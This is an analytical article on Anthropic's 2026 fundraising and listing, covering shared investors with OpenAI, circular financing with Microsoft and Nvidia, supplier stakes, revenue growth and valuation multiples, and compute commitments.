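The overlap kept growing, and by September 2026 the data company PitchBook counted at least 95 investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI, nearly a third of Anthropic's roughly 300 backers. PitchBook's lists include some investors that bought shares indirectly from employees or earlier investors and may have had no contact with either company's management.

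Sound Ventures, an investment firm co-founded by the talent manager Guy Oseary, was one of the first to hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It already owned OpenAI shares when it considered investing in Anthropic in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the firm asked Altman and Amodei for permission, and both agreed. So Amodei had accepted money from an OpenAI shareholder almost three years before Series G.

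A few of OpenAI's backers stayed out. Ethan Choi of Khosla Ventures, one of OpenAI's earliest investors, said that some venture firms had relaxed their standards on conflicts of interest because companies like these might not come along again. Josh Kushner of Thrive Capital, another OpenAI investor, described his firm as "serial monogamists". Khosla Ventures has, however, invested in four companies that work on AI coding: Cognition, Replit, Lovable and Emergent. Its founder, Vinod Khosla, says they are pursuing very different markets.

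### The case for holding several companies

Investors who backed both Anthropic and OpenAI defend doing so in much the same way, saying that ChatGPT is largely a consumer product while Anthropic sells mainly to developers. Communications Today's article points out that this was becoming less true by February 2026, because OpenAI was promoting its own tool for developers and Claude had become popular with consumers.

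Ryan Daniels, a co-founder of the legal AI start-up Crosby, considers two companies competitors if a customer who buys from one no longer needs the other. Sequoia has invested in both Crosby and Harvey, a larger legal AI company, and by Daniels's standard the two may not compete. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools surely do, at least for the many programmers who need only one.

A stronger argument is that late investors have little power to help either company win. A venture firm that owns a tenth of a start-up and sits on its board can do a lot to help it, and gives something up if it also helps a rival. GIC led Series G and by its own account is one of Anthropic's largest investors, yet it owns only about 1%. An investor with a stake that small is more like a shareholder in a listed company, and few people object when asset managers such as Fidelity routinely own shares in competing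 listed companies.

Holding several companies also protects an investor against choosing the wrong one. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group said that few large funds want to admit they missed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures described backing a competitor as a gamble. It may ruin a firm's relationship with a winner it already has a stake in, but it may also earn great returns. Das's account is more candid than the talk of separate markets and probably explains more.

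The AI companies also had a reason to accept shared investors. Both were raising very large sums in the same weeks, and few firms could invest hundreds of millions of dollars at once. If both had refused every investor with a stake in the other, each would have lost some of those firms.

### Leaks, loyalty and competition

Michael Torosian, a partner at the law firm Baker Botts, considers information leakage the main risk. An investor in a private company may see its sales, costs and plans, any of which would help a competitor set prices or time a product launch. Some investors try to prevent leaks by assigning different partners to the rival companies and forbidding them to share what they learn. Torosian said some start-ups had discussed enforcing non-disclosure agreements or other legal protections.

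OpenAI gives certain financial data only to backers above a minimum size, according to a person familiar with its practice, so many small shareholders have nothing sensitive to leak. The risk of leaks is greater with firms that have large stakes or have led rounds. Coatue led Series G, co-led Series H and owns OpenAI shares. Internal barriers to sharing information are probably weakest at the top of such firms, where the same few people decide how much to invest in each company.

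An investor that reveals nothing about either company to the other can still favour one of them, for example by putting more money into it, introducing customers to it first, or recommending it to a talented engineer. Brad Gerstner, Altimeter's founder, dismissed this worry in 2024, saying that great start-ups "win or lose on the field".

A case from health care suggests that founders take such conflicts more seriously. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture firm, had invested in Ambience Healthcare before its growth fund backed a competitor, Abridge, in June 2025. Its health care fund had not approved the deal in advance. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, later met Ambience's leaders to reassure them, and the firm went on to co-lead Ambience's next funding round. Anthropic has far more investors to choose from than a start-up does, so it would be less exposed if one of them favoured OpenAI.

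Shared ownership could also weaken competition. A fund that owned 0.5% of both Anthropic and OpenAI would lose nothing if a price war moved $10 billion of value from one company to the other, but it would lose $50 million if the price war destroyed $10 billion of value. The fund would therefore prefer both companies to keep their prices high, even if each could gain by undercutting the other. Economists disagree about how much this affects companies in practice.

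A shared owner can soften competition only if it influences prices or plans, or if managers take its other holdings into account. Most Series G investors had stakes too small for that kind of influence. By February 2026, OpenAI was also pursuing Anthropic's developers and Claude was gaining consumers, which suggests that competition between the two companies had not softened.

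## What did Microsoft and Nvidia's money buy?

Most Series G investors could profit only if their shares gained value. Microsoft and Nvidia could also profit from Anthropic's spending, because they sell the cloud capacity and chips it needs. Their investment came out of a commercial agreement that the three companies announced on November 18, 2025, seven weeks before the first reports of the round.

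### The agreement of November 2025

Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to contract for additional capacity of up to one gigawatt (Anthropic, 2025). The gigawatt figure measures the electricity the computers draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia published the same announcement on their own sites.

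Microsoft gained products to sell as well as a large customer. Businesses could use Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications, and Microsoft promised to keep offering Claude in its Copilot assistants. Microsoft already had a large investment in OpenAI, so offering Claude also made it less dependent on one developer.

Nvidia gained business from a customer that also trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Under the agreement, Anthropic would use up to a gigawatt of computing capacity on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, and the two companies' engineers would adapt Claude to Nvidia's chips and future Nvidia chips to Claude. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner.

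The words "up to" made each investment figure a maximum. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its shareholders that month that its investment was "subject to certain closing conditions". The joint announcement gave no share price or payment dates, so it did not rule out payment in instalments at prices set by later rounds. Anthropic's promise to spend $30 billion was firmer than the investors' promises because it was not qualified by "up to".

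### How much Microsoft and Nvidia paid

Anthropic counted only "a portion" of these investments in Series G and did not give the amount. Microsoft's share can be estimated from its later accounts. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment for the quarter ending in June 2026, when Anthropic sold Series H shares at $589.01. That was 2.27 times the Series G price of $259.14 listed on Forge, so a stake bought at the Series G price would have gained $1.27 for every dollar invested. A $3.2 billion gain therefore implies that Microsoft paid about $2.5 billion.

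The estimate depends on how Microsoft valued the shares. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon valued its Anthropic preferred stock at the equivalent of $564 a share, slightly below the Series H price. If Microsoft used the same value, it had paid about $2.7 billion. Either way, it had used roughly half of its $5 billion. Microsoft may have paid some of that after February, since Amazon was still buying Series G stock in the second quarter.

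Nvidia's payment is much harder to determine. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter from late January to late April, shows $18.6 billion spent on stakes in private companies and similar assets, and another $27 billion in remaining investment commitments. Cape Fear Advisors compared the 2026 filings of Anthropic and its partners and found that none of Nvidia's named Anthropic. Nvidia's Series G investment could have been almost any amount below $10 billion.

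Even so, Microsoft and Nvidia supplied at most about $13 billion of Series G, so the other investors must have supplied at least $17 billion, well above the $10 billion Anthropic first sought.

Both companies bought more shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026. Microsoft paid $1 billion, bringing its total to about $3.5 billion, and Nvidia paid $10 billion. Cape Fear Advisors links this purchase to Nvidia's 2025 pledge, but says the link is its own inference. The pledge could cover at most part of the purchase, because Nvidia had already used some of the pledge in Series G and had less than $10 billion of it left.

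### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then uses the money to buy from the supplier. This would happen, for example, if Microsoft bought $5 billion of Anthropic shares, the most it was allowed to buy, and Anthropic spent all the money on Azure.

| Step | Microsoft's accounts | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft buys shares | Cash falls by $5 billion and investments rise by $5 billion. No revenue or profit. | Cash and shareholders' equity rise by $5 billion. No revenue. |
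| Anthropic uses Azure | Revenue rises by $5 billion, and so do costs such as electricity and chips, by a smaller amount. | Expenses rise by $5 billion, and the cash is gone. |
| New investors pay a higher share price | Microsoft records a gain on its investment. | No effect from Microsoft's shares. |

Microsoft has in effect paid for its shares with computing capacity. At the end it has its $5 billion back, less the cost of providing the service, and still owns the shares. If the service cost $3 billion to provide, the shares really cost Microsoft $3 billion. Anthropic has received $5 billion of computing and given up about 1.3% of the company at the Series G valuation.

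Nothing in this is improper. Microsoft provided the computing, and the $5 billion is real revenue as long as Microsoft paid a fair price for the shares. If it overpaid, the excess would amount to a hidden discount on the cloud service. But Microsoft's revenue has grown by $5 billion without any money coming in from outside the two companies.

Nvidia's investment can come back to it less directly, through Microsoft's orders. Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips, installs them in its data centres and rents the capacity to Anthropic.

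Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, a chip company that leases it computing equipment, is a more direct case of a supplier lending to its customer. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent. Anthropic can't draw any of this as cash. The rent is about $125.2 billion over five years, so Broadcom could lend Anthropic about a third of what it charges.

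### Does it make demand look larger than it is?

Investors read a $30 billion cloud contract as evidence that customers want computing power, and a cloud company can use it to justify building more data centres. If the customer is paying with its supplier's money, the contract partly reflects the supplier's optimism. Axios's *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) described the deal as an example of AI developers and cloud providers becoming intertwined while competing.

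Defenders of these deals can answer that suppliers' money pays for only a small part of Anthropic's computing. People who use Claude pay for the rest, along with investors who have nothing to sell to the company.

For Microsoft alone, that answer is convincing. By the time of the listing, Anthropic had committed to pay Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft's estimated $3.5 billion investment would cover about 7% of that.

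The answer is weaker once Nvidia's money is included, and it should be included because Azure runs on Nvidia's chips. In 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia pledged $15 billion, half of Anthropic's $30 billion commitment. If Nvidia paid nearly all of its pledge in Series G, the two companies had invested more than $23 billion by November 2026, again about half of the larger commitment. If Nvidia paid very little in Series G, their investment was a bit under 30% of that commitment.

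Customers have paid Anthropic more than Microsoft and Nvidia have. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Rijo, which is more than the two suppliers' $15 billion pledge. The Azure commitment is about $7 billion a year, so six months of revenue would pay for more than two years of it. Some of that revenue comes from Microsoft, which is also a Claude customer.

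But Azure is only one of Anthropic's bills. Citing the prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. To cover them, revenue would have to more than double from its annualized first-half level, and it would also have to cover salaries and other costs. This is possible at Anthropic's recent growth rate, but otherwise investors must make up the difference.

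At its listing, Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion, or 22% of the total, from seven suppliers. Microsoft and Nvidia provided at most about 42% of the Series G money.

These figures show that Anthropic did not depend on its suppliers for most of its cash. They are weaker evidence about demand, because the outside investors who risked their own money on Anthropic's growth could be wrong about how much customers will eventually pay.

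The contract probably affected Microsoft's backlog more than its revenue. Microsoft reported that its backlog of commercial work, contracted for but not yet delivered, rose by 84% in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion. Anthropic's original $30 billion would account for about a tenth of that increase, assuming Microsoft counted all of it. The part that Microsoft financed itself would be less than 1% of the total backlog. A larger share depends on Anthropic continuing to raise money from others.

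### Could losses spread?

If Anthropic could not pay its bills, a supplier that owned its shares would lose revenue just as its investment fell in value. The supplier might also have data centres it had built for Anthropic and could not fill.

Microsoft could absorb this fairly easily. Based on the estimate of what it paid, its Anthropic shares were worth roughly $9 billion at the listing price, and its contract with Anthropic brings in about 2% of its annual revenue. Its operating income was $155 billion in the year to June 2026. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter that autumn, so its $10 billion purchase equalled about eight days of sales. A general fall in spending on AI chips would hurt Nvidia far more than the loss of its Anthropic shares.

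Some smaller suppliers are much more exposed. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments equalled 39% of revenue at both Broadcom and Akamai, a cloud services company, and 63% at SpaceX. At Nscale, a young data-centre company, it was about 23 times revenue. These companies would be in trouble if Anthropic stopped paying, whether or not they owned any of its shares. Most of the danger comes from depending on one customer, though circular financing adds to it.

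### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google have much larger stakes in Anthropic than Microsoft does, and they also sell it more computing power. The table combines figures from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft's investment and stake are estimates based on its reported gain.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
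|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion | About $3.5 billion |
| Stake after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% | Under 1% |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion | About $9 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending commitment | $110 billion to April 2036 | $121.3 billion to July 2033 | $47.2 billion to June 2033 |
| Investment as a share of the commitment | 16% | 27% | 7% |

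Amazon, Google and Microsoft have together invested about a fifth of what Anthropic has committed to spend with them. That share is highest for Google, which makes its deal the most circular by this measure, and lowest for Microsoft. Anthropic owes Amazon and Google the full commitment whether or not it uses the computing capacity.

The newer contracts link investment and spending more openly than the 2025 announcement did. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue, and that some of Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. The contracts published with the prospectus omit the targets.

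Much of Amazon's stake comes from notes it bought in 2023 and 2024. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that the notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05, depending on the year. Before the 10-for-1 split, those prices would have been about $20.90 and $50.50, which match the $20.93 block of shares in Series G and the $50.48 block in Series E. The cheapest Series G shares therefore almost certainly came from Amazon's notes. Amazon has not yet converted most of its remaining notes, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%.

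Businesses can also buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue this way between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. Its fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

This gives the cloud companies a good view of a competitor's business. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same customers, and Amazon sells its Nova models. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warned that they can see its prices and might give their own needs priority when computing capacity is short. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep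 kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

Large stakes also give Amazon and Google a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. When a customer chooses Claude over Amazon's Nova, Amazon can still earn a fee on the sale and revenue from the computing, and its Anthropic shares may gain value. Microsoft owns too little of Anthropic for a rise in share value to matter much, and it benefits mainly as a seller. All three companies hold non-voting stock in Anthropic.

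### The private placement of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic completed a sale of 313 million non-voting shares to seven companies for $26.0 billion. The sale was a private placement, open only to chosen buyers rather than to the public. The buyers paid $83 a share, the same price public investors paid in the listing.

| Buyer | Amount | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Cloud capacity and AI chips |
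| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Leased computing equipment |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | Memory chips |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Cloud capacity |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Part of TSMC, which manufactures chips |

Anthropic paid its banks no commission on these shares, which saved it roughly $176 million at the public offering's rate of about 56 cents a share. The buyers also did not agree to a lock-up, the usual promise not to sell for a set period after a listing, but the law still restricts resale of the shares.

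At least $12.5 billion of the money was already on offer to Anthropic. Zinner explains that Google's purchase used up $10 billion of the $20 billion Anthropic could still request from Google. AMD's purchase counted towards its earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic installed AMD chips. Anthropic got this cash sooner and without having to meet the original conditions, but it gave up the same amount of later funding. Microsoft and Nvidia may have been using what remained of their 2025 pledges. Only the $2.5 billion from Broadcom, Micron and TSMC looks entirely new.

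The buyers had committed fixed sums, so a higher share price meant fewer shares. Nvidia's $10 billion bought 120 million shares, or 0.9% of the company. At the Series G price of $25.91, adjusted for the split, it would have bought 386 million. For any part of the 2025 pledge that Nvidia paid in November, Anthropic therefore issued less than a third as many shares as it would have in February.

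## Did Anthropic's revenue support a $380 billion valuation?

The Series G round valued Anthropic at about 27 times its run-rate revenue and 83 times its recognised 2025 revenue. That price made sense only if revenue kept growing very fast, and it did. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025, according to the amended prospectus as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). These figures do not establish whether Anthropic can turn that revenue into enough profit.

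### What Anthropic reported in February

Anthropic published no income statement with the round. It reported a revenue run rate of $14 billion and said this figure had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. It also said that more than 500 customers spent over $1 million a year, and that the number spending over $100,000 had grown sevenfold in a year. Eight of the Fortune 10, the ten largest US companies by revenue, used Claude. Claude Code accounted for $2.5 billion of the run rate, or about 18%, and more than half of that came from businesses.

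The customer counts are hard to interpret. The spending thresholds are run rates, so a company that spent $84,000 in one month could count as a $1 million customer. The 500 large customers could account for as little as $500 million of the $14 billion. Anthropic did not say how much the eight Fortune 10 companies paid.

The growth claim is easier to check. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) lists recognised revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. The slight shortfall in 2024 does not contradict Anthropic's claim, which was about run rate rather than recognised revenue.

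### The 4% of GitHub commits

Anthropic also cited "a recent analysis" that estimated Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits on GitHub, double the share of a month earlier. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and a commit is a saved set of changes. Anthropic did not name the analysis, but O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) published the same figure in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* a week before the announcement. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI.

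The firm credits the chart to its "Tokenomics Team" and GitHub and notes that Claude Code generated it, but the credit doesn't include the counting method. The simplest method would be to search for the line naming Claude as co-author, which Claude Code adds to commits by default. That would miss commits from users who remove the line, and it would count a one-word correction the same as a new program. Public commits also exclude private code, where most businesses do their work.

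SemiAnalysis sells a forecasting model of Anthropic's economics, so it benefits from interest in Anthropic. O'Laughlin and colleagues also predicted that Claude Code would write more than 20% of daily commits by the end of 2026. Even if the 4% figure was right, it is weak evidence about revenue, because a commit could come from a $20-a-month subscriber or from a company paying far more for usage. The doubling in a month is more informative, as long as the team counted the same way both times.

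### Why the two multiples differ so much

Recognised revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period. The table shows how far a run rate can exceed recognised revenue when a company sells $100 million in January and its sales grow by 20% a month.

| Month | Sales in the month | Run rate | Revenue since January 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $100 million | $1.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
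| April | $173 million | $2.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| July | $299 million | $3.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| October | $516 million | $6.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| December | $743 million | $8.9 billion | $4.0 billion |

In December this company can report a run rate of $8.9 billion, although its revenue for the year was only $4.0 billion. Anthropic similarly ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, having recognised $4.6 billion in revenue that year.

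The $380 billion valuation was 83 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but the business was much larger by the time of the investment. The valuation was 27 times the February run rate. Using the run rate assumes that customers will keep spending at the latest rate, which is a less safe assumption for Anthropic, which mostly charges by use, than for a company with annual subscriptions.

A valuation of 27 times run-rate revenue was fairly normal for a large private AI company. In the PitchBook note *Anthropic*, Rolfes (2026) put OpenAI at 26 to 34 times, the data and AI company Databricks at about 25 and xAI at 78. Many of the same investors had bought shares in these companies, so the comparison can't rule out that all the prices were too high.

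### How much growth the price required

Rolfes also calculated the revenue that would justify Anthropic's $965 billion Series H valuation, assuming a 12% annual return for investors and 3% growth after 2030. Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in 2030. If it kept 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion that year.

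The required revenue is proportional to the valuation, so a $380 billion valuation requires about $136 billion to $177 billion of revenue in 2030. That is 10 to 13 times the February run rate, or growth of roughly 70% to 80% a year. Anthropic had been growing by more than 900% a year, so its growth could slow to that rate and still justify the price. But if Anthropic kept only 15% of its revenue as profit, it would need at least twice as much revenue.

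### The case for paying it

Coding was the main reason to expect the growth to last. A full Claude subscription cost up to $200 a month, or about $7 a day, while O'Laughlin and colleagues estimated that a typical US knowledge worker cost $350 to $500 a day. An employer paying $7 a day for an agent would break even if it saved each worker about ten minutes a day. Many programmers also didn't use coding agents yet. O'Laughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which only 31% did.

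Large employers were starting to buy Claude for many staff at once. The consulting firm Accenture had agreed to train 30,000 people on it. Anthropic earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses, and those that started with one use tended to add others.

Later figures support the claim about expansion. Net revenue retention compares a group of customers' spending now with its spending a year earlier, including customers that have left. In June, Rolfes conservatively estimated Anthropic's at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts it at about 900% for the period to September 2026. If that is right, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before and account for most of Anthropic's growth.

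### Who measured Claude's popularity?

The best-known figure for Claude's lead is a 54% share of enterprise coding, which Rolfes cites as evidence that the lead will last. The figure comes from a survey of 495 enterprise decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* identifies as an Anthropic investor. Menlo gains if people believe Claude is ahead, and it chose the sample, the questions and the definition of the market, though nothing suggests that it falsified the results.

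Stack Overflow has less reason to favour Anthropic, although it licenses its content to AI developers. Its figure on coding agents covers the whole market, so it doesn't show how many of those programmers used Claude.

The prospectus contains firmer evidence of adoption, since it counts payments and a company can be sued for false statements in it. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 and more than 30% of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Sacra puts the number of customers at that level above 11,900 and says they supplied 74% of revenue, which works out at about $2 million each. Claude was clearly in wide use at large companies by then, but the figures cover only Anthropic's own sales, and many of these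 customers probably also paid OpenAI or Google.

### Large customers and short contracts

Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which cites Reuters. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that each accounted for 12%, or about $550 million.

The draft prospectus did not name Anthropic's two largest customers, but some investors had earlier guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which are both coding tools. If so, the risk was greater than the percentages suggest, because both tools compete with Claude Code and let users switch to models from OpenAI, Google and others. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, would also have been one of Anthropic's largest customers as well as an investor and a supplier.

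This dependence decreased as revenue grew. According to Sacra, no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the period to September 2026, and the five largest together supplied about a quarter.

Short contracts with customers remained a problem. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that businesses paying by use supplied about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of them could cut their spending or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic had to pay for much of its computing capacity whether it used it or not. In June it had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue for that quarter. It has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years.

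Rolfes argues that leaving Claude is harder for customers than their contracts suggest. Companies have built Claude into the systems they use to test and release software, and replacing it takes work even if a rival's model scores better. Anthropic's total revenue has so far kept growing even when rivals have caught up. That growth doesn't show how many customers would stay if Claude were clearly worse or more expensive for a long time.

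Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Lower prices can increase usage, so the net loss was probably smaller.

### Gross and net revenue

When a business buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some similar sales. On a $100 sale with a $20 fee, Anthropic's method (gross reporting) gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's (net reporting) gives $80, but the profit is the same under both.

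According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting test is whether a company is the principal in the sale or an agent for someone else. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, said this depends on who controls the client relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. McKenna said two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions without either necessarily being wrong.

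A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that reporting revenue on a net basis would lower it by 6% to 10%. That would put the February run rate at about $13 billion and the $380 billion valuation at 29 or 30 times run-rate revenue.

The effect may be larger. Lichtenberg reports that these fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so they totaled at least that much, or about 17% of revenue. If the same share applied in February and all of it was sales fees, the multiple would have been about 33. The share was probably lower then, because sales through cloud partners were growing in importance.

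Net reporting matters more for comparisons with OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's about $40 billion. Deducting 17% would leave Anthropic with about $54 billion, so the difference in accounting explains less than half of the gap.

### How revenue grew after the round

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $19 billion in March to $30 billion in April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and reached $47 billion by late May. Futurum Group also reports that the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year passed 1,000 in early April.

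Readers can use the prospectus to check these run rates against the accounts. The table's figures for the first and fourth quarters of 2025 come from subtracting the other quarters from published totals.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | About 78% |
| Q4 2025 | About $2.0 billion | About 45% |
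| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | About 134% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue supports its reported run rates. A run rate of $14 billion a year implies $3.5 billion a quarter, and Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion. Its second-quarter revenue annualises to $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate it reported in May.

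Judged on these later revenue figures alone, the February price was justified and probably cheap. The $380 billion valuation was 8 times the May run rate and less than 6 times annualized third-quarter revenue. Revenue now has to grow by only 20% to 30% a year to reach the $136 billion to $177 billion that the valuation requires in 2030.

### The slowdown in the third quarter

Growth fell sharply over the summer of 2026. Anthropic gave investors its first figure for third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion, at a meeting on October 14, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. The company raised this to $17.0 billion in its amended prospectus in November. By either figure, revenue grew less than in the previous quarter, both in dollars and in percentage terms.

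Monthly growth was weaker still. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, noted that Anthropic reported a run rate of $65 billion for July, or about $5.4 billion in sales that month. The quarter's final total leaves an average of $5.8 billion for August and September. Revenue was growing by around 4% or 5% a month, compared with about 35% a month in the spring. Blodget called this flattening, which is a little strong, since 4.5% a month compounds to about 70% a year.

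Rival models probably explain part of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, wrote that by late October Google's newest Gemini model was outperforming Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. Blodget wrote that some companies were using cheaper Chinese models for part of their work. If these explanations are right, customers can move their spending quickly, as the sceptics feared.

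Blodget and Mowshowitz also mention that businesses may use less AI in August. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Deutscher reports that Anthropic needed more hardware than it had planned for, so it bought more at short notice and at high prices. A company with falling demand would be unlikely to do that, though Anthropic also uses its hardware to train new models. One quarter is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

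### What investors could have known in February

AllMind notes that before the prospectus, Anthropic had published run rates but no figures for quarterly revenue, profit margin or customer concentration. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes said outsiders still lacked audited earnings and could not tell how much revenue came from the largest customers or how much future usage customers had committed to.

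The lead investors would normally have seen monthly sales and the largest accounts, including the two that supplied a quarter of revenue. They probably also saw that growth was slowing. Quarterly growth fell from 109% to about 45% during 2025, before they agreed to the $350 billion pre-money valuation in early January 2026.

Nobody could have known that revenue would then triple. SemiAnalysis got the direction roughly right, predicting in early February that Claude Code would drive exceptional growth in 2026 and that a shortage of compute would be the main limit. But even in June, when the May run rate was known, Rolfes expected recognised revenue of only $35 billion to $44 billion for the whole year. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months, and would reach about $50 billion for the year even if sales did not grow in the fourth quarter.

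The price did not depend on that surge. If revenue had kept growing by 45% a quarter, it would have reached about $6.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $25 billion at an annual rate. The $380 billion valuation would then have been about 15 times annualized revenue, which is expensive but defensible for a company growing more than fourfold a year.

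## What did Anthropic need $30 billion for?

Anthropic planned to spend the Series G money on research, products and infrastructure. All three depend on compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run Anthropic's models. According to Dina, compute and infrastructure cost the company $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024 and more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses.

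An AI developer has to commit to much of this spending before the revenue arrives, because it must train a model before selling it, and the data centres needed to serve customers take a long time to build. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic arranges capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, or be unable to pay if it orders too much.

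Suppose a developer expects revenue of $50 billion in two years and orders $25 billion of compute. If revenue is only $20 billion, the developer can't cover the compute bill, let alone salaries. If customers want $100 billion of its products, it may have to turn half of them away or rent more capacity at whatever price it can get.

Anthropic's results show the benefit of ordering compute early and the cost of ordering too little. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the company's compute spending fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew much faster than the bill for capacity it had already ordered. Anthropic then ran short of compute and spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that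 compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second.

### Training, customers and staff

Anthropic's operating costs for the first half of 2026 were about $17.0 billion. According to Kahn, $2.4 billion of that, equal to about 15% of revenue, went to serving customers, and $9.7 billion went to compute for research and development. The $9.7 billion figure looks mislabelled, because BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, gives nearly $9 billion for all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure. It is more likely the whole research and development budget, including researchers' pay. That would leave about $4.9 billion for sales, administration and the fees that cloud partners keep when they resell Claude.

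Subtracting the cost of serving paying customers from the total compute bill leaves at least $6.5 billion, or nearly three-quarters of the bill. Most of that probably went to training new models and running experiments, though some may have gone to serving people who use Claude for free.

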